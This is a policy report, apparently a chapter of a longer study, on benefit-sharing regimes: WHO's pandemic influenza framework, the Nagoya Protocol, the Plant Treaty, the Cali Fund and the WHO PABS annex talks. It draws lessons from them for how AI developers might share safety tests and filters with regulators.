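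### How many people would 11% protect?

WHO's latest estimate, for 2023, is that factories could make 4.13 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in a moderate case and 8.26 billion in the best case if they switched from seasonal vaccine. The estimate appears in *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), an article by a Sanofi employee and a former employee of the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus. According to the article, most people would probably need two doses of an H5N1 vaccine.

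| | Moderate case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| World production | 4.13 billion doses | 8.26 billion doses |
| WHO's 11% | 454 million doses | 909 million doses |
| People covered at two doses each | 227 million | 454 million |
| Share of a world population of about 8.2 billion | 2.8% | 5.5% |

That could protect many health workers and other people at high risk in poorer countries, but it is far too little for general vaccination. The 11% also includes doses that companies have only reserved for WHO to buy, so someone would have to raise the money for them during the emergency.

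Because WHO receives a percentage of pandemic vaccine production, it also gets fewer doses when production falls. Factories can make a lot of pandemic vaccine only if they already make a lot of seasonal vaccine, and high-income and upper-middle-income countries use 97% of seasonal vaccine. If people in those countries stop getting their yearly flu shot, WHO will get less pandemic vaccine.

### What happened in 2009

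The framework has never been used in a pandemic. The nearest evidence comes from the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began while governments were still negotiating the framework. Wealthy countries had reserved much of the early vaccine, and poorer ones relied on donations from governments and companies. WHO delivered about 78 million doses to 77 countries, but the first shipments arrived only in January 2010, after the autumn wave had peaked in much of the northern hemisphere.

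WHO says its contracts have now secured about four times as much vaccine as was available in that pandemic. It must mean available through WHO, since 11% of production could hardly be four times what the whole world made. On paper this is a large improvement, and signed contracts should also save the months WHO would otherwise spend asking for donations.

Supply was only part of the difficulty in 2009. Donated vaccine is of little use to a country whose regulator cannot approve it, and according to the WHO plan, 22% of the countries eligible for vaccine through WHO either did not authorise it for use or did not accept it.

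WHO has since spent some of the Partnership Contribution on supporting regulators, who did much better in the next pandemic. By the end of June 2021, 47 of the 48 countries receiving this money had authorised at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Of the 45 with suitable data, 87% had done so within 15 days of WHO listing the vaccine for emergency use. WHO attributes part of the improvement to its support. This is plausible, but COVID-19 was a far worse emergency, and regulators without the money may also have moved faster than in 2009.

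### What could stop the doses arriving

The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, not seasonal influenza or other diseases, so its vaccine contracts did not help countries that were short of COVID-19 vaccine. At the end of 2021, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, 75% of people in wealthy countries had received two doses, while in some of the poorest countries fewer than 2% had received one.

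The same article explains why an influenza contract might also fail. Even if a company intends to send WHO its 10%, its government could stop the doses from leaving the country. During COVID-19, 104 countries banned or limited exports of vaccines or the materials for making them. The European Union allowed exports only if they did not threaten its own advance orders, and India restricted exports when infections surged at home.

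The WHO review identified this danger in 2016 and recommended asking countries that make vaccine to commit to letting manufacturers release WHO's share as they produce it. Nine years later, the article still left open whether the exports would be possible.

Many rich governments hold advance purchase agreements with vaccine manufacturers, which reserve doses or factory capacity before a pandemic starts. According to the article, manufacturers must honour these agreements first. The WHO contracts promise doses in real time, meaning as the factory makes them, but nobody has found out what a manufacturer would do if it could not meet both promises.

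Production might start late, too. Factories cannot make seasonal and pandemic vaccine at the same time, so somebody has to decide when to switch, weighing extra deaths from seasonal influenza against a delay in pandemic vaccine. WHO also can't distribute a vaccine until it has passed WHO's quality checks, known as prequalification. In October 2016, seven manufacturers had a prequalified influenza vaccine, which would shorten the checks on a new one.

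WHO has few ways to enforce the bargain on either side. It can refuse viruses to a company that will not sign, but the reviewers warned that this could harm public health, because the company might be unable to make vaccine. WHO therefore escalates slowly, from letters to talks with the company's home government, and cuts off access only as a last resort. By 2016 this approach had helped move two stalled negotiations forward.

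WHO has even less power over countries. The reviewers found that the response to H7N9, another bird flu strain, was prompt in 2013, but that some countries then began sharing fewer viruses with pandemic potential. The framework has given countries reasons to share, but they can still withhold samples, as Indonesia did. Companies can also increasingly work from a virus's genetic sequence, which the contracts do not cover, without receiving a sample.

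### Complaints from both sides

The industry's main complaint is that it has little say in how WHO spends its money. The 2025 article, whose two authors own shares in vaccine companies, calls the principle of the vaccine commitments highly equitable. But it says that manufacturers feel WHO gives too little weight to their comments on its spending plans, and that it is hard to tell from WHO's reports how much better prepared the world is. It also says the private sector does not consider the model fit for purpose, and warns against copying it into the broader pathogen-sharing system planned under the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

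They would rather see governments build up demand for seasonal vaccine, buy in advance for poorer countries and negotiate exemptions from export bans before a pandemic. These proposals would also bring manufacturers more sales, but the export exemptions would address what is probably the framework's greatest weakness.

Some makers of diagnostic tests told the 2016 reviewers that it was unfair to charge them every year when they rarely use the network. The reviewers pointed out that these companies still earn money from products that past access made possible.

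Campaigners for access to medicines think the framework asks too little of companies. Knowledge Ecology International (2023) objected that a draft of the pandemic treaty that borrowed the PIP menu made giving WHO 20% of production only one option, and did not say what the others would be. The group also wanted benefits to include inventions, cell lines, manufacturing know-how and rights in data, which would help countries make products themselves.

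The influenza contracts support the campaigners on this point. Companies could choose what to offer, and they promised products rather than technology. A country that receives 10% of a company's vaccine still depends on that company, and Africa still has no factory that makes influenza vaccine in bulk. Even so, the menu of options probably helped persuade companies to sign, and 15 contracts for doses are more useful in a pandemic than a stricter agreement that no company accepts.

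### What could carry over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI safety methods is to sign contracts before a crisis. For example, a frontier developer could agree that if testers find its model helping criminals break into hospital computers, it will have a fixed number of days to give regulators in every participating country a test for the problem and a filter to block it. The developer would have time to consider the terms, and the regulators could rehearse using the tools.

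Governments would have less reason to hoard these tools than they had to hoard vaccine, because sending a filter to Ghana doesn't reduce the supply at home. They might still block a transfer on security grounds, so the developer's home government should also sign and promise not to block the agreed transfers.

A menu would also suit AI, because the holders of safety methods vary widely. A large developer could lend staff, pay for computing power or run tests for a country that has no testers, while a university could train regulators. The influenza contracts suggest that companies would leave out know-how if they could. An AI menu could require developers to share some, for example by hosting a regulator's staff while they learn to run evaluations. This would teach practical skills without requiring the developer to reveal its training recipes.

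The case for funding laboratories as well as products is even stronger. In 2009 some countries could not use vaccine that was available to them, and a ministry without trained testers could likewise do little with a free test harness. AI companies could pay a fixed share of the running costs of a network of public testing institutes, divided among them by sales as in the influenza formula. The payment should change with the actual costs, so that it does not stay at its first-year level as the influenza payment has.

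All of this assumes that developers would sign, and most countries have no equivalent of a virus sample to offer them.

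## What has the Nagoya Protocol delivered?

Governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010, and it came into force in 2014. It supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) and covers most non-human genetic material, from medicinal plants to soil bacteria, unless a more specialised arrangement such as WHO's influenza framework applies. By March 2026 it had 142 parties, not including the United States, which never ratified the convention.

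Under the protocol, each government writes its own rules, and each user negotiates separately with that government and sometimes with a village too. There is no common list of benefit-sharing options like the one in WHO's influenza contracts.

### The right to refuse

Benefit-sharing goes back to the 1970s, when poorer states campaigned to restructure the world economy so that they could develop faster. Richer states rejected most of the programme, and *Just and enduring benefit sharing under the Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction Agreement* (Humphries, 2026) describes benefit-sharing as what remained. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised national sovereignty over genetic resources, and in exchange governments agreed to make access to them easier.

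A government can also waive its right to refuse. Of the parties that reported on this, 74 require consent in some or all cases and 21 have decided not to require it.

### From a collecting permit to a face cream

Suppose a German skincare company wants to test extracts of a shrub that grows around a village in Cameroon. It can look up the rules on the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, a website where parties to the protocol publish their laws, contacts and permits. It then applies to Cameroon's competent national authority, the office that can approve such requests, for prior informed consent. This is permission from officials who know how the company plans to use the plant.

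In Cameroon the consent lasts one year and lets the company negotiate with the plant's provider, in this case the village. The company and the village sign a contract, which the protocol calls mutually agreed terms. Cameroon's 2021 law requires the contract to specify how the company will use the plant sustainably and how it will share the benefits. Part of the benefits must go to nature protection, sustainable use or the development of local communities. With both the consent and the contract, the company can get a permit.

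Cameroon should then publish the permit on the Clearing-House, which turns it into an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. Anyone who later receives the sample can use the certificate to show that the company obtained it legally.

After the sample reaches Germany, the duties fall on Germany and the company. Every party to the Protocol must take measures to ensure that people who use genetic resources in its territory obtained them in line with the provider country's law. It must also name at least one checkpoint, an office that collects information from users. The company's researchers may have to make a declaration during the research, and the company makes one at the final stage of developing the cream. The checkpoint can then publish a notice, called a checkpoint communiqué, so that Cameroon learns how its shrub has been used.

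Once the cream is on sale, the contract determines what the company owes. A village that negotiated 2% of sales should receive that share, while one that negotiated a training course gets the course, however well the cream sells. If the company stops paying, somebody in Cameroon has to notice and probably has to pursue the company abroad.

### How the European Union checks users

The European Union's Regulation 511/2014 requires users to "exercise due diligence" to find out whether they obtained a resource legally and are sharing the benefits fairly. They must keep records for 20 years after they finish using the resource. Member states' authorities collect users' declarations and check that they comply.

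In several German cases, users could not at first produce a consent or a contract. Germany fined two of these users, and the others obtained the papers afterwards, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), which draws on reports from 96 parties. In other cases, German officials asked the provider country whether its law applied, got no reply and had to drop the case, even though the users may have broken the law.

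The United Kingdom, now outside the EU, has sent 12 advisory letters to organisations that did not comply. South Korea has six checkpoints in different ministries, which can investigate an alleged breach and recommend corrections. Many other countries use customs officers, patent offices or drug regulators as checkpoints, who already see products or samples in their work.

Most parties have done much less. Of the 78 with measures to check users, 19 have dealt with a breach. Only 33 parties have a checkpoint that has received information from a user. The CBD Secretariat describes the number of known breaches as very low, but this is weak evidence that users obey the rules, because checkpoints that receive no information will not find many breaches.

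### The record since 2018

The Secretariat compared the position in March 2026 with February 2018.

| | February 2018 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 105 | 142 |
| Parties with laws, policies or administrative measures on access and benefit-sharing | 75 | 110 |
| Parties with an authority that can grant access | 57 | 105 |
| Parties with at least one checkpoint | 29 | 65 |
| Parties that have published certificates | 12 | 34 |
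| Certificates published | 146 | 6,269 |
| Checkpoint notices published | 0 | 371 |

The number of certificates has grown impressively, but governments have issued about 24,000 permits, nearly four times as many. Some permits have no certificate because they were ordinary export papers or lacked the contract that a certificate requires, and others are still waiting for an official to upload them. There is about one checkpoint notice for every 17 certificates, so provider countries rarely learn through this channel what users did with a sample.

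The parties reported receiving only about $53 million since the protocol came into force, for genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. This figure is a midpoint between the lowest and highest readings of national reports that used different currencies, periods and methods. India received $34.6 million of the total, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million. Ten of the 23 countries that gave a figure reported less than $100,000 each.

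Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, read 103 national reports and arrived at almost the same total, $54 million. They found that 65 of the reporting countries had national laws on access and benefit-sharing, and only 22 of those had received any money. Averaged across all 65, the payments come to about $96,000 per country per year. WHO's influenza framework has collected $350 million over a slightly longer period.

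The true total must be higher than $53 million. South Korea keeps payments confidential to protect companies' trade secrets, South Africa's figure leaves out what companies paid directly to harvesters, and many governments have no system for tracking payments. Even three times that amount would be less than half of what WHO collected.

Of the parties that require consent, more reported receiving non-monetary benefits (59) than payments (28). The most common benefits were research results, followed by joint scientific work and training. Malawian researchers learned genomic analysis, and some took funded doctorates at partner institutions. Costa Rica has received 99 final research reports and 33 publications since 2020. No one has estimated the monetary value of these benefits, which makes them easy to undervalue.

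### A village in Ethiopia and a resin from Bhutan

Ethiopia has an agreement covering the commercial use of *Osyris*, or East African sandalwood. According to the government's report, the project created more than 130 permanent jobs. It also paid for the electricity infrastructure that gives Lemat Village pumped water 24 hours a day. Conservation became a priority once the tree had commercial value, and nurseries now grow it for reintroduction into the rangelands.

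This is the government's own account, but the benefits are specific enough to check. They are probably worth much more than the $71,022 in monetary benefits that Ethiopia reported for all its agreements combined. Ethiopian law reserves a share of any money for the local community and puts the rest into a fund for conservation and community projects.

In Bhutan, a private company developed a health supplement from shilajit, a tar-like substance that people collect from mountain rocks and use in traditional medicine. Officials could not identify which community had provided it, so the company signed its agreement only with the government. Bhutan has a fund that supports community conservation projects, so some people may have gained indirectly, but no community took part in the negotiation or had a claim under the contract.

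Of the $35,539 Bhutan reported from agreements involving traditional knowledge, $29,096 went directly to the groups that had provided the resources and knowledge. One community, for example, makes massage balms from a local ginger with technical help from the National Biodiversity Centre. These agreements worked because officials knew whom to pay, but paying the right community may be impossible where many share the same knowledge.

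Traditional knowledge has generally brought in little money. Only ten parties reported any payments for it, and only 3% of certificates cover it. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (2026) told the parties it was concerned about the moderate progress on the traditional knowledge provisions and asked for more training. Setting a high price in advance does not seem to help. Peru fixed the rate for traditional knowledge at 15% of net sales, and thinks this may be one reason it has struggled to conclude agreements.

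### The Plant Treaty's standard contract

Bhutan's problem is even harder for crop breeders. A modern wheat variety may have ancestors from a dozen countries, and a breeder who had to bargain with each country would probably give up.

The 2001 International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) avoids such bargaining for 64 food crops and forages. A breeder who wants seed from a participating gene bank accepts a standard, non-negotiable contract. Any payments go into a common fund for farming projects in developing countries, regardless of where the seed came from. India and Malaysia exempt the listed crops from their national procedures under the Nagoya Protocol.

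This has worked well for access, and breeders and researchers have received several million seed samples under the contract. It has worked much less well for payment. A company that sells a new variety made with this material owes 0.77% of its sales (1.1% less 30%), or $77,000 on sales of $10 million, if it restricts other breeders from using the variety for research and breeding. Otherwise, payment is voluntary.

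Breeding takes years, and a company that wants to avoid paying can use other seed or leave its variety open to other breeders. The first payment of any size came in 2018, twelve years after the members agreed on the contract, when a vegetable seed company paid about $119,000. Most of the fund's money has come from governments. In 2013 the members began negotiating a subscription, under which companies would pay a regular share of their seed sales and no one would have to trace which seed went into each variety.

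The Plant Treaty shows that a standard contract can remove nearly all the bargaining, but it does not show that a common fund will raise more money than separate contracts.

### Researchers' complaints and providers' complaints

Researchers complain that permits delay their work. The national reports make this plausible, because procedures differ between countries, even in the order of the steps. Cameroon requires consent, then a contract, then a permit. In Malta the contract is the permit, while Peru issues a resolution and a separate access contract. A scientist who samples the same mosquito species in five countries may therefore have to learn a different procedure for each. Thirty parties have published their procedures on the Clearing-House, and 11 have published model contract clauses.

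The people who handle applications often struggle too. A request may require knowledge of biodiversity law, genetics, biotechnology and contract negotiation, and few offices have staff who know all of these. In some countries the official responsible for access also attends the international negotiations and has other duties unrelated to genetic resources.

Researchers have a strong case that the system is confusing, but they do not yet have a measure of how much the confusion has harmed science. Permit counts leave out projects that researchers abandoned or moved elsewhere. Governments have also made exceptions that should spare many scientists. France, for instance, exempts common laboratory model species and samples that laboratories collect to control health hazards, and several countries exempt non-commercial research.

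Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a large company spends from several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year on complying with benefit-sharing laws, and that a few spend more than $10 million. The payments reported by all countries together average about $6 million a year, less than some companies each spend on compliance. Both writers advise such companies for a living, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a UN biodiversity fund, so they have reasons to dislike the present system. But even at the low end of their estimate, twenty large companies would together spend about as much on compliance as all the provider countries receive in reported payments.

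Provider countries complain that they receive little, and the sums above support their complaint. Brazil reported about $2 million from benefit-sharing over some 25 years, and its benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025. Humphries cites Michiels and colleagues (2021) and Wynberg (2023) as evidence that this model of access and benefit-sharing is not meeting expectations.

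These complaints are compatible. Companies and researchers can spend a great deal on the system while provider countries receive very little, because most of the spending goes on lawyers, tracking systems and paperwork.

### Why has so little money come back?

One explanation is that national offices are weak. About two thirds of African parties and three quarters of those in the Asia-Pacific region have no checkpoint, and Germany's letters went unanswered when nobody at the other end had time to reply. India's results also support this explanation. It has a large system, with payments reaching 10,414 local biodiversity committees and more than 210 individual claimants, and it received about two thirds of all the money. But 43 of the 65 countries with national laws received nothing that they could report, so a law and an office are not enough.

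Another explanation is that most samples are worth very little. Most permits are for non-commercial research, which produces papers but no profits. Commercial research can take decades to reach a product, if it ever does. Costa Rica has been making commercial agreements since the 1990s, and its early agreements with pharmaceutical companies brought no significant benefits. It has since turned to cosmetics, plant medicines and food supplements, which reach the market sooner. The parties may therefore receive somewhat more money over time, but Costa Rica's experience with medicines and Brazil's 25 years suggest that the total will not grow much.

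Morgera, Switzer and Geelhoed (2019), in *Possible Ways to Address Digital Sequence Information*, a study for the European Commission, put more weight on the bilateral design, in which one user bargains with one provider. Because several countries often share the same species, a company can shop around for the easiest terms, and the competition pushes payments down. They also argue that bargaining over each exchange has drawn attention away from wider cooperation on conservation. The study mainly concerns digital sequence information, genetic code held as data, for which the CBD's members have since created a separate fund. But the point about shopping around applies equally to physical samples such as leaves and seeds.

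The low value of samples and the bilateral design make each other worse, and some simple arithmetic shows how. If *p* is the chance that a sample leads to a product, *B* is what the provider would then receive, and *c* is what both sides together spend on the contract, the expected gain from making a contract is

*p* × *B* − *c*.

Suppose one sample in 1,000 leads to a product, each such product earns the provider $2 million, and negotiating a contract costs $10,000 in staff and legal time. The expected payment per sample is $2,000, so the two sides lose $8,000 on average by negotiating. With a standard contract that costs $200, they gain $1,800. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever most samples are worth less than the cost of bargaining over them.

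This suggests that the sums are small mainly because most samples have low value, and that the bilateral design then uses up much of the money. Provider countries lose part of the rest because of weak offices. A standard contract would save a lot of effort, but the Plant Treaty's experience suggests that it would not by itself make provider countries rich.

In 2024 a Convention on Biological Diversity decision asked for a study of the root causes of poor implementation and compliance under the Protocol. A draft decision for the parties' October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, circulated by the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity with its own amendments, urged governments to publish step-by-step procedures and standard forms and to get their checkpoints working. Standard forms are probably the most useful of these measures because they would lower the cost of each contract. Under the draft,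 every user would still have to negotiate with every provider.

### Licensing AI safety methods one at a time

Holders of AI safety methods could easily repeat this mistake. If eight frontier developers each negotiated separately with 100 regulators, the result would be 800 agreements. If all the developers and regulators accepted one standard contract, they would need 108 signatures. Separate agreements would be hardest on the smallest regulators, which might have one official to deal with all eight developers.

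A standard contract would suit methods that a holder can share only with vetted institutions. It could have a few fixed versions, with stricter storage and copying rules for riskier material. Case-by-case decisions would then be needed only for the few items where the recipient and purpose really matter, such as a full set of hazardous biology questions.

The compliance certificate is also worth copying. A regulator could be vetted once and receive a certificate that every developer accepts, instead of proving its good faith to each of them. Certificates have worked only partly under the Nagoya Protocol because each government must publish its own, and 30 of the 64 governments that issue permits have published none. A single body that issued the certificates for AI would avoid this problem.

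The Nagoya record also strengthens the case for asking developers for training and a fixed yearly payment instead of a royalty, which may never be paid.

Under the Nagoya Protocol, a company usually applies to a government for something it hopes to profit from, and a slow permit delays its research. With AI, a government would apply to a company for something that protects the public, and people may already be using the chatbot it wants to test while it waits for a reply. The standard contract should therefore set a deadline for the developer's reply, and it could treat silence as consent for low-risk methods.

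## What happens to benefit-sharing when the thing shared is information?

A vaccine maker signs WHO's influenza contract because it needs a virus, and a skincare company applies for a Nagoya permit because it needs a plant. Both arrangements work only while the user needs a physical sample. Laboratories can now read an organism's genetic code and post it online as digital sequence information, and for many purposes the code is enough. A company that designs a product from the code doesn't need to request a sample, so nobody has the chance to make it sign a contract.

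Most AI safety methods are also information that people can copy, so governments' two efforts to fix this problem are the closest precedent for sharing them. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) have created a fund that asks companies for a small share of their income, regardless of which genetic sequences they used. WHO's member states are negotiating the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system as an annex to the 2025 Pandemic Agreement.

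### The coronavirus genome of January 2020

On 11 January 2020 the virologist Edward Holmes posted the genome of a new coronavirus on a public website, on behalf of a Chinese team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai. In an accompanying note, they invited anyone to use the data and asked only that people get in touch before publishing results in a journal. By 13 January the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine.

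The vaccine's designers could work so fast because it was an mRNA vaccine, which gives the body's cells instructions for making one protein from the virus. To write the instructions, they needed the genetic code for that protein, not the virus itself. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

None of the older agreements applied. WHO's contracts cover only influenza, and the United States is not a party to the Nagoya Protocol. Moderna also received no sample from China that a permit could have covered. It sold about $18 billion of its COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 and owed nothing for the genome.

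The open release very probably saved lives, since every week of delay would have postponed the vaccine for everybody. But the countries that supported quick sharing did not benefit equally. The Caribbean Community told WHO negotiators in July 2026 that after viruses and sequences were shared promptly, small island states had waited at the end of the queue because they had little money to spend. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) reported the remark in *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* for Third World Network, a campaigning organisation that supports developing countries in these talks.

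China could not have kept the viral genome sequence to itself for long, even if it had tried. Health officials confirmed a case in the United States on 20 January, and any well-equipped laboratory with a patient sample could then sequence the virus.

Companies can also avoid a benefit-sharing contract by working from a sequence instead of a physical sample. Third World Network's *Submission of views on "Issues for Further Consideration"* calls this the dematerialisation of genetic resources, and cites a 2019 report that a company had avoided a benefit-sharing obligation over Ebola in this way. The submission adds that most databases do very little to ensure that users share benefits, and that many sequences have no recorded country of origin.

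### The Cali Fund

A Nagoya-style contract is impossible when the country of origin is unknown, because nobody knows whom to pay. To deal with this, the CBD's members created the Cali Fund at a conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, through the decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). The fund collects money from whole industries and does not try to match each payment to a sequence. According to its *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026), it is the first fund of its kind to rely mainly on private companies.

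The fund expects contributions from companies in sectors that benefit directly or indirectly from sequence data. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading*, from a French news service on seeds and biotechnology, gives the proposed thresholds. A company should pay if it meets at least two of these three conditions:

- total assets of $20 million
- annual turnover of $50 million
- average annual profit of $5 million over the previous three years

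The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. If companies can choose between them, paying on revenue is cheaper for any company whose profit exceeds 10% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $18 billion and a profit of $12 billion would pay $18 million on revenue or $120 million on profit. A biotechnology firm with assets of $30 million, sales of $60 million and no profit would exceed two of the thresholds but owe nothing if it chose to pay on profit.

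Almost nobody has paid into the Cali Fund so far. The first contribution was $1,000 from a British start-up, TierraViva AI, according to Eco-Business' *'Cali Fund' aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. A spokesperson for the convention said that the payment showed the fund was fully operational, and that many discussions about further payments were under way. A year after the launch, Inf'OGM could find only that one contribution. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) described the fund as "nearly empty" when governments met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026.

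Companies pay most of WHO's influenza contribution without being legally bound to, so the fact that payment is voluntary does not fully explain companies' reluctance to pay into the Cali Fund. Influenza companies depend on WHO's laboratories, whereas sequence databases stay open to companies that give the fund nothing. A company that pays into the fund while its competitors do not also raises its own costs.

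The conference president's draft decision for Yerevan, also called *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, dealt with this mainly through certificates. A company that paid at the indicative rate would receive a certificate for that year. If governments recognised the certificate in their own law, it could protect the company from separate claims by each country whose sequences it had used. Companies might well pay for that protection. But the draft only invited governments to say what a certificate would need to contain and what they would have to do to give it legal force. Meanwhile, the fund's steering committee would issue certificates on a trial basis.

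The draft also reaffirmed the two rates and set up a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. It included a request for views on an additional way of paying, based on a company's products and services instead of its whole income. Companies would probably find this fairer, but someone would have to work out which products had used sequence data, and the fund was meant to avoid that task.

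The draft would also give half of the money to developing countries and countries in economic transition, mostly according to an index of their biodiversity, and half to Indigenous peoples and local communities. The steering committee could start paying out before the 2028 conference only if the fund reached $150 million. At 0.1% of revenue, that would take contributions from companies with combined revenue of $150 billion. Carbon Brief reports that countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan, but the fund still needs contributors.

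### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, calls for much larger contributions than the Cali Fund does. KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials* reproduces the main clause. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it makes against the pathogen, as it makes them. It donates at least 10% of its production and reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO then distributes the products according to risk and need.

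The share is nearly twice the 11% that WHO has secured for pandemic influenza, and it includes treatments and tests for other diseases as well as vaccines. But the duty applies only to manufacturers that sign a contract with WHO, so the annex has to give companies a reason to sign. Governments have not agreed on one.

They also have not agreed on money. According to *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*, part of a Health Policy Watch series by researchers at the Geneva Graduate Institute, some countries want companies to pay only for running the system, while others want payments that rise with sales of the resulting products. The researchers did see the European Union begin to accept that companies should also share products in lesser international emergencies, such as the 2026 Ebola outbreak in central Africa.

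### The African and European models

In July 2026 the Africa Group and the European Union each presented a design for the system. Both designs use a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a Geneva Telegram from the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, on what terms others may use them, and when the duty to share benefits begins.

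Under the African design, called the federated model, each country keeps its sequences in a database of its choice, ideally its own. A researcher in Brussels who wanted to compare Ebola sequences from four countries would register once with a central hub run by WHO, accept the terms, and receive a single credential. The researcher would then submit the analysis to a secure system that reaches all four databases, which would run it and return only the results. The researcher could download the raw sequences only if the countries allowed it.

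Manufacturers would also have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before they got access. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, reports that this contract would commit them to donating 10% of any products they develop and supplying another 10% at cost. Critics, including the EU, worry that a central system would slow research. In response, the African proposal cites a European network for human genomic data that works similarly across 22 countries and can respond to queries in about 5 to 30 minutes.

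A half-hour query would hardly matter to a vaccine programme, but the comparison doesn't show whether every country would have a working database. Scientists in many African countries lack the laboratories and computers for this, which is partly why the Africa Group wants the system to include funding for them.

The EU's hybrid model starts from the fact that scientists already share sequences in many places. It offers three routes for both samples and data, color-coded like traffic lights.

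| Route | What the user accepts before access |
|---|---|
| Green | A shipping agreement for samples, or a database's ordinary terms for data, without any duty to share benefits |
| Orange | The same, plus a commitment to sign a WHO contract later |
| Red | A WHO contract with duties to share benefits |

Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, whose organisation opposes the model, say that the EU prefers the green route. They trace the orange route to the EU's own Nagoya regulation, which lets users obtain a pathogen quickly in an international emergency if they complete the contracts within a set period. They point out that the hybrid model removes both this deadline and any consequence for a company that never signs.

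Events in 2026 give the EU's starting point some support. When hantavirus broke out, researchers in Switzerland published one of the first sequences on the Pathoplexus database without restrictions. Ugandan and Congolese researchers put their Ebola sequences on the same database but restricted how others may use them. The Geneva researchers conclude that no single set of rules can govern every pathogen database.

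The green route could still carry some duties, because a scientist's free choice of database has little bearing on what a company should owe when it makes a vaccine from the data.

### The dispute over standard contracts

In December 2025 the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, which together represent more than 80 countries and about three quarters of the world's population, submitted drafts of three standard contracts. One covers transfers of samples between laboratories in WHO's network, another transfers to companies and other outsiders, and the third sequence data. Under all three, anyone holding a sample or sequence could pass it on only to someone who had signed a contract ("no contract, no transfer").

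South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, describes the terms. They include:

- a yearly payment of up to 1.5% of gross revenue from each product
- at least 20% of production during a pandemic, half of it donated
- 20% of production at not-for-profit prices during lesser international emergencies
- royalty-free licences that WHO could pass to manufacturers in developing countries, covering know-how and cell lines as well as patents
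- a ban on intellectual property claims over the samples, the sequences and anything that users develop from them

On sales of $18 billion, 1.5% would be $270 million, 15 times the Cali Fund's charge on the same revenue. Companies would probably find the ban on intellectual property harder to accept, because they rely on patents to recover development costs. South Centre itself describes an intermediate position, in which companies keep their patents and license them to WHO without charge.

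South Centre's main objection to the draft under negotiation in March 2026 was that countries would have a firm duty to hand over pathogens, but no government would have to make its companies sign a contract or enforce one they had signed. The draft also no longer included a clause delaying countries' duties until enough manufacturers had joined, so Indonesia could be obliged to send its viruses to a system that no vaccine maker belonged to.

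This is a fair complaint, and a minimum number of manufacturers seems an easy remedy. The case for requiring every user of a sequence to register is more contested. Developing countries say that if people can download data anonymously, WHO will have to track thousands of users and chase them for benefits afterwards. The Brussels Times opinion article *Open access or open extraction* likewise argues that a drug company could download a sequence without leaving a record.

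Supporters of registration also deny that it ends openness. GISAID, the database that many laboratories used to share coronavirus genomes, requires users to identify themselves and accept terms, yet Germany has described it as open access. A contract need not cause delays in an emergency if companies have signed it beforehand. But WHO's influenza contracts took years to negotiate, and a company without a contract would have no access to the data when its vaccine was needed.

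### Why the talks will run to May 2027

According to WHO, countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they finish the annex. KEI (2026) told the negotiators that the draft at the end of April had 7,882 words and 450 sets of brackets, which mark disputed wording. Countries missed their first deadline in May 2026, and on 22 May the World Health Assembly gave them another year.

Almost every regional group that spoke at the start of the September round asked for binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Countries also moved closer in that round on what should happen after a laboratory finds a dangerous pathogen. The country would assess the risk, notify WHO, make the material and sequence available through designated bodies, and attach a permanent identifier to both (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO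 Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

Countries have not agreed to make any of this a legal duty. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that there would be no obligation to share while richer countries refused contracts for the early stages of an outbreak. Indonesia tried to strike the same bargain in 2006, but that one did not cover sequences.

The talks also face competition from bilateral health agreements. By late April 2026 the United States had signed nearly three dozen, under which countries would share samples and data with the American government in exchange for aid. An American company that could get pathogens this way would have less need for a WHO contract.

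After the November round, WHO announced that governments still intended to finish the annex in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

### Charging at the point of sale

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), the campaign group that had criticised an earlier draft for asking too little of companies, disagrees with the negotiators about when the duty to share products should apply. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a note written for the September round, argues that it should apply when a manufacturer registers or sells the products, and that access to pathogens and sequences could then be much freer.

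Love argues that companies will often be able to get a pathogen elsewhere, as they could with COVID-19, so they will have no incentive to sign a benefit-sharing agreement. Love also argues that restrictions on sequences hinder research that combines them with clinical records, protein structures, wastewater tests and other data, because each source would need its own chain of custody.

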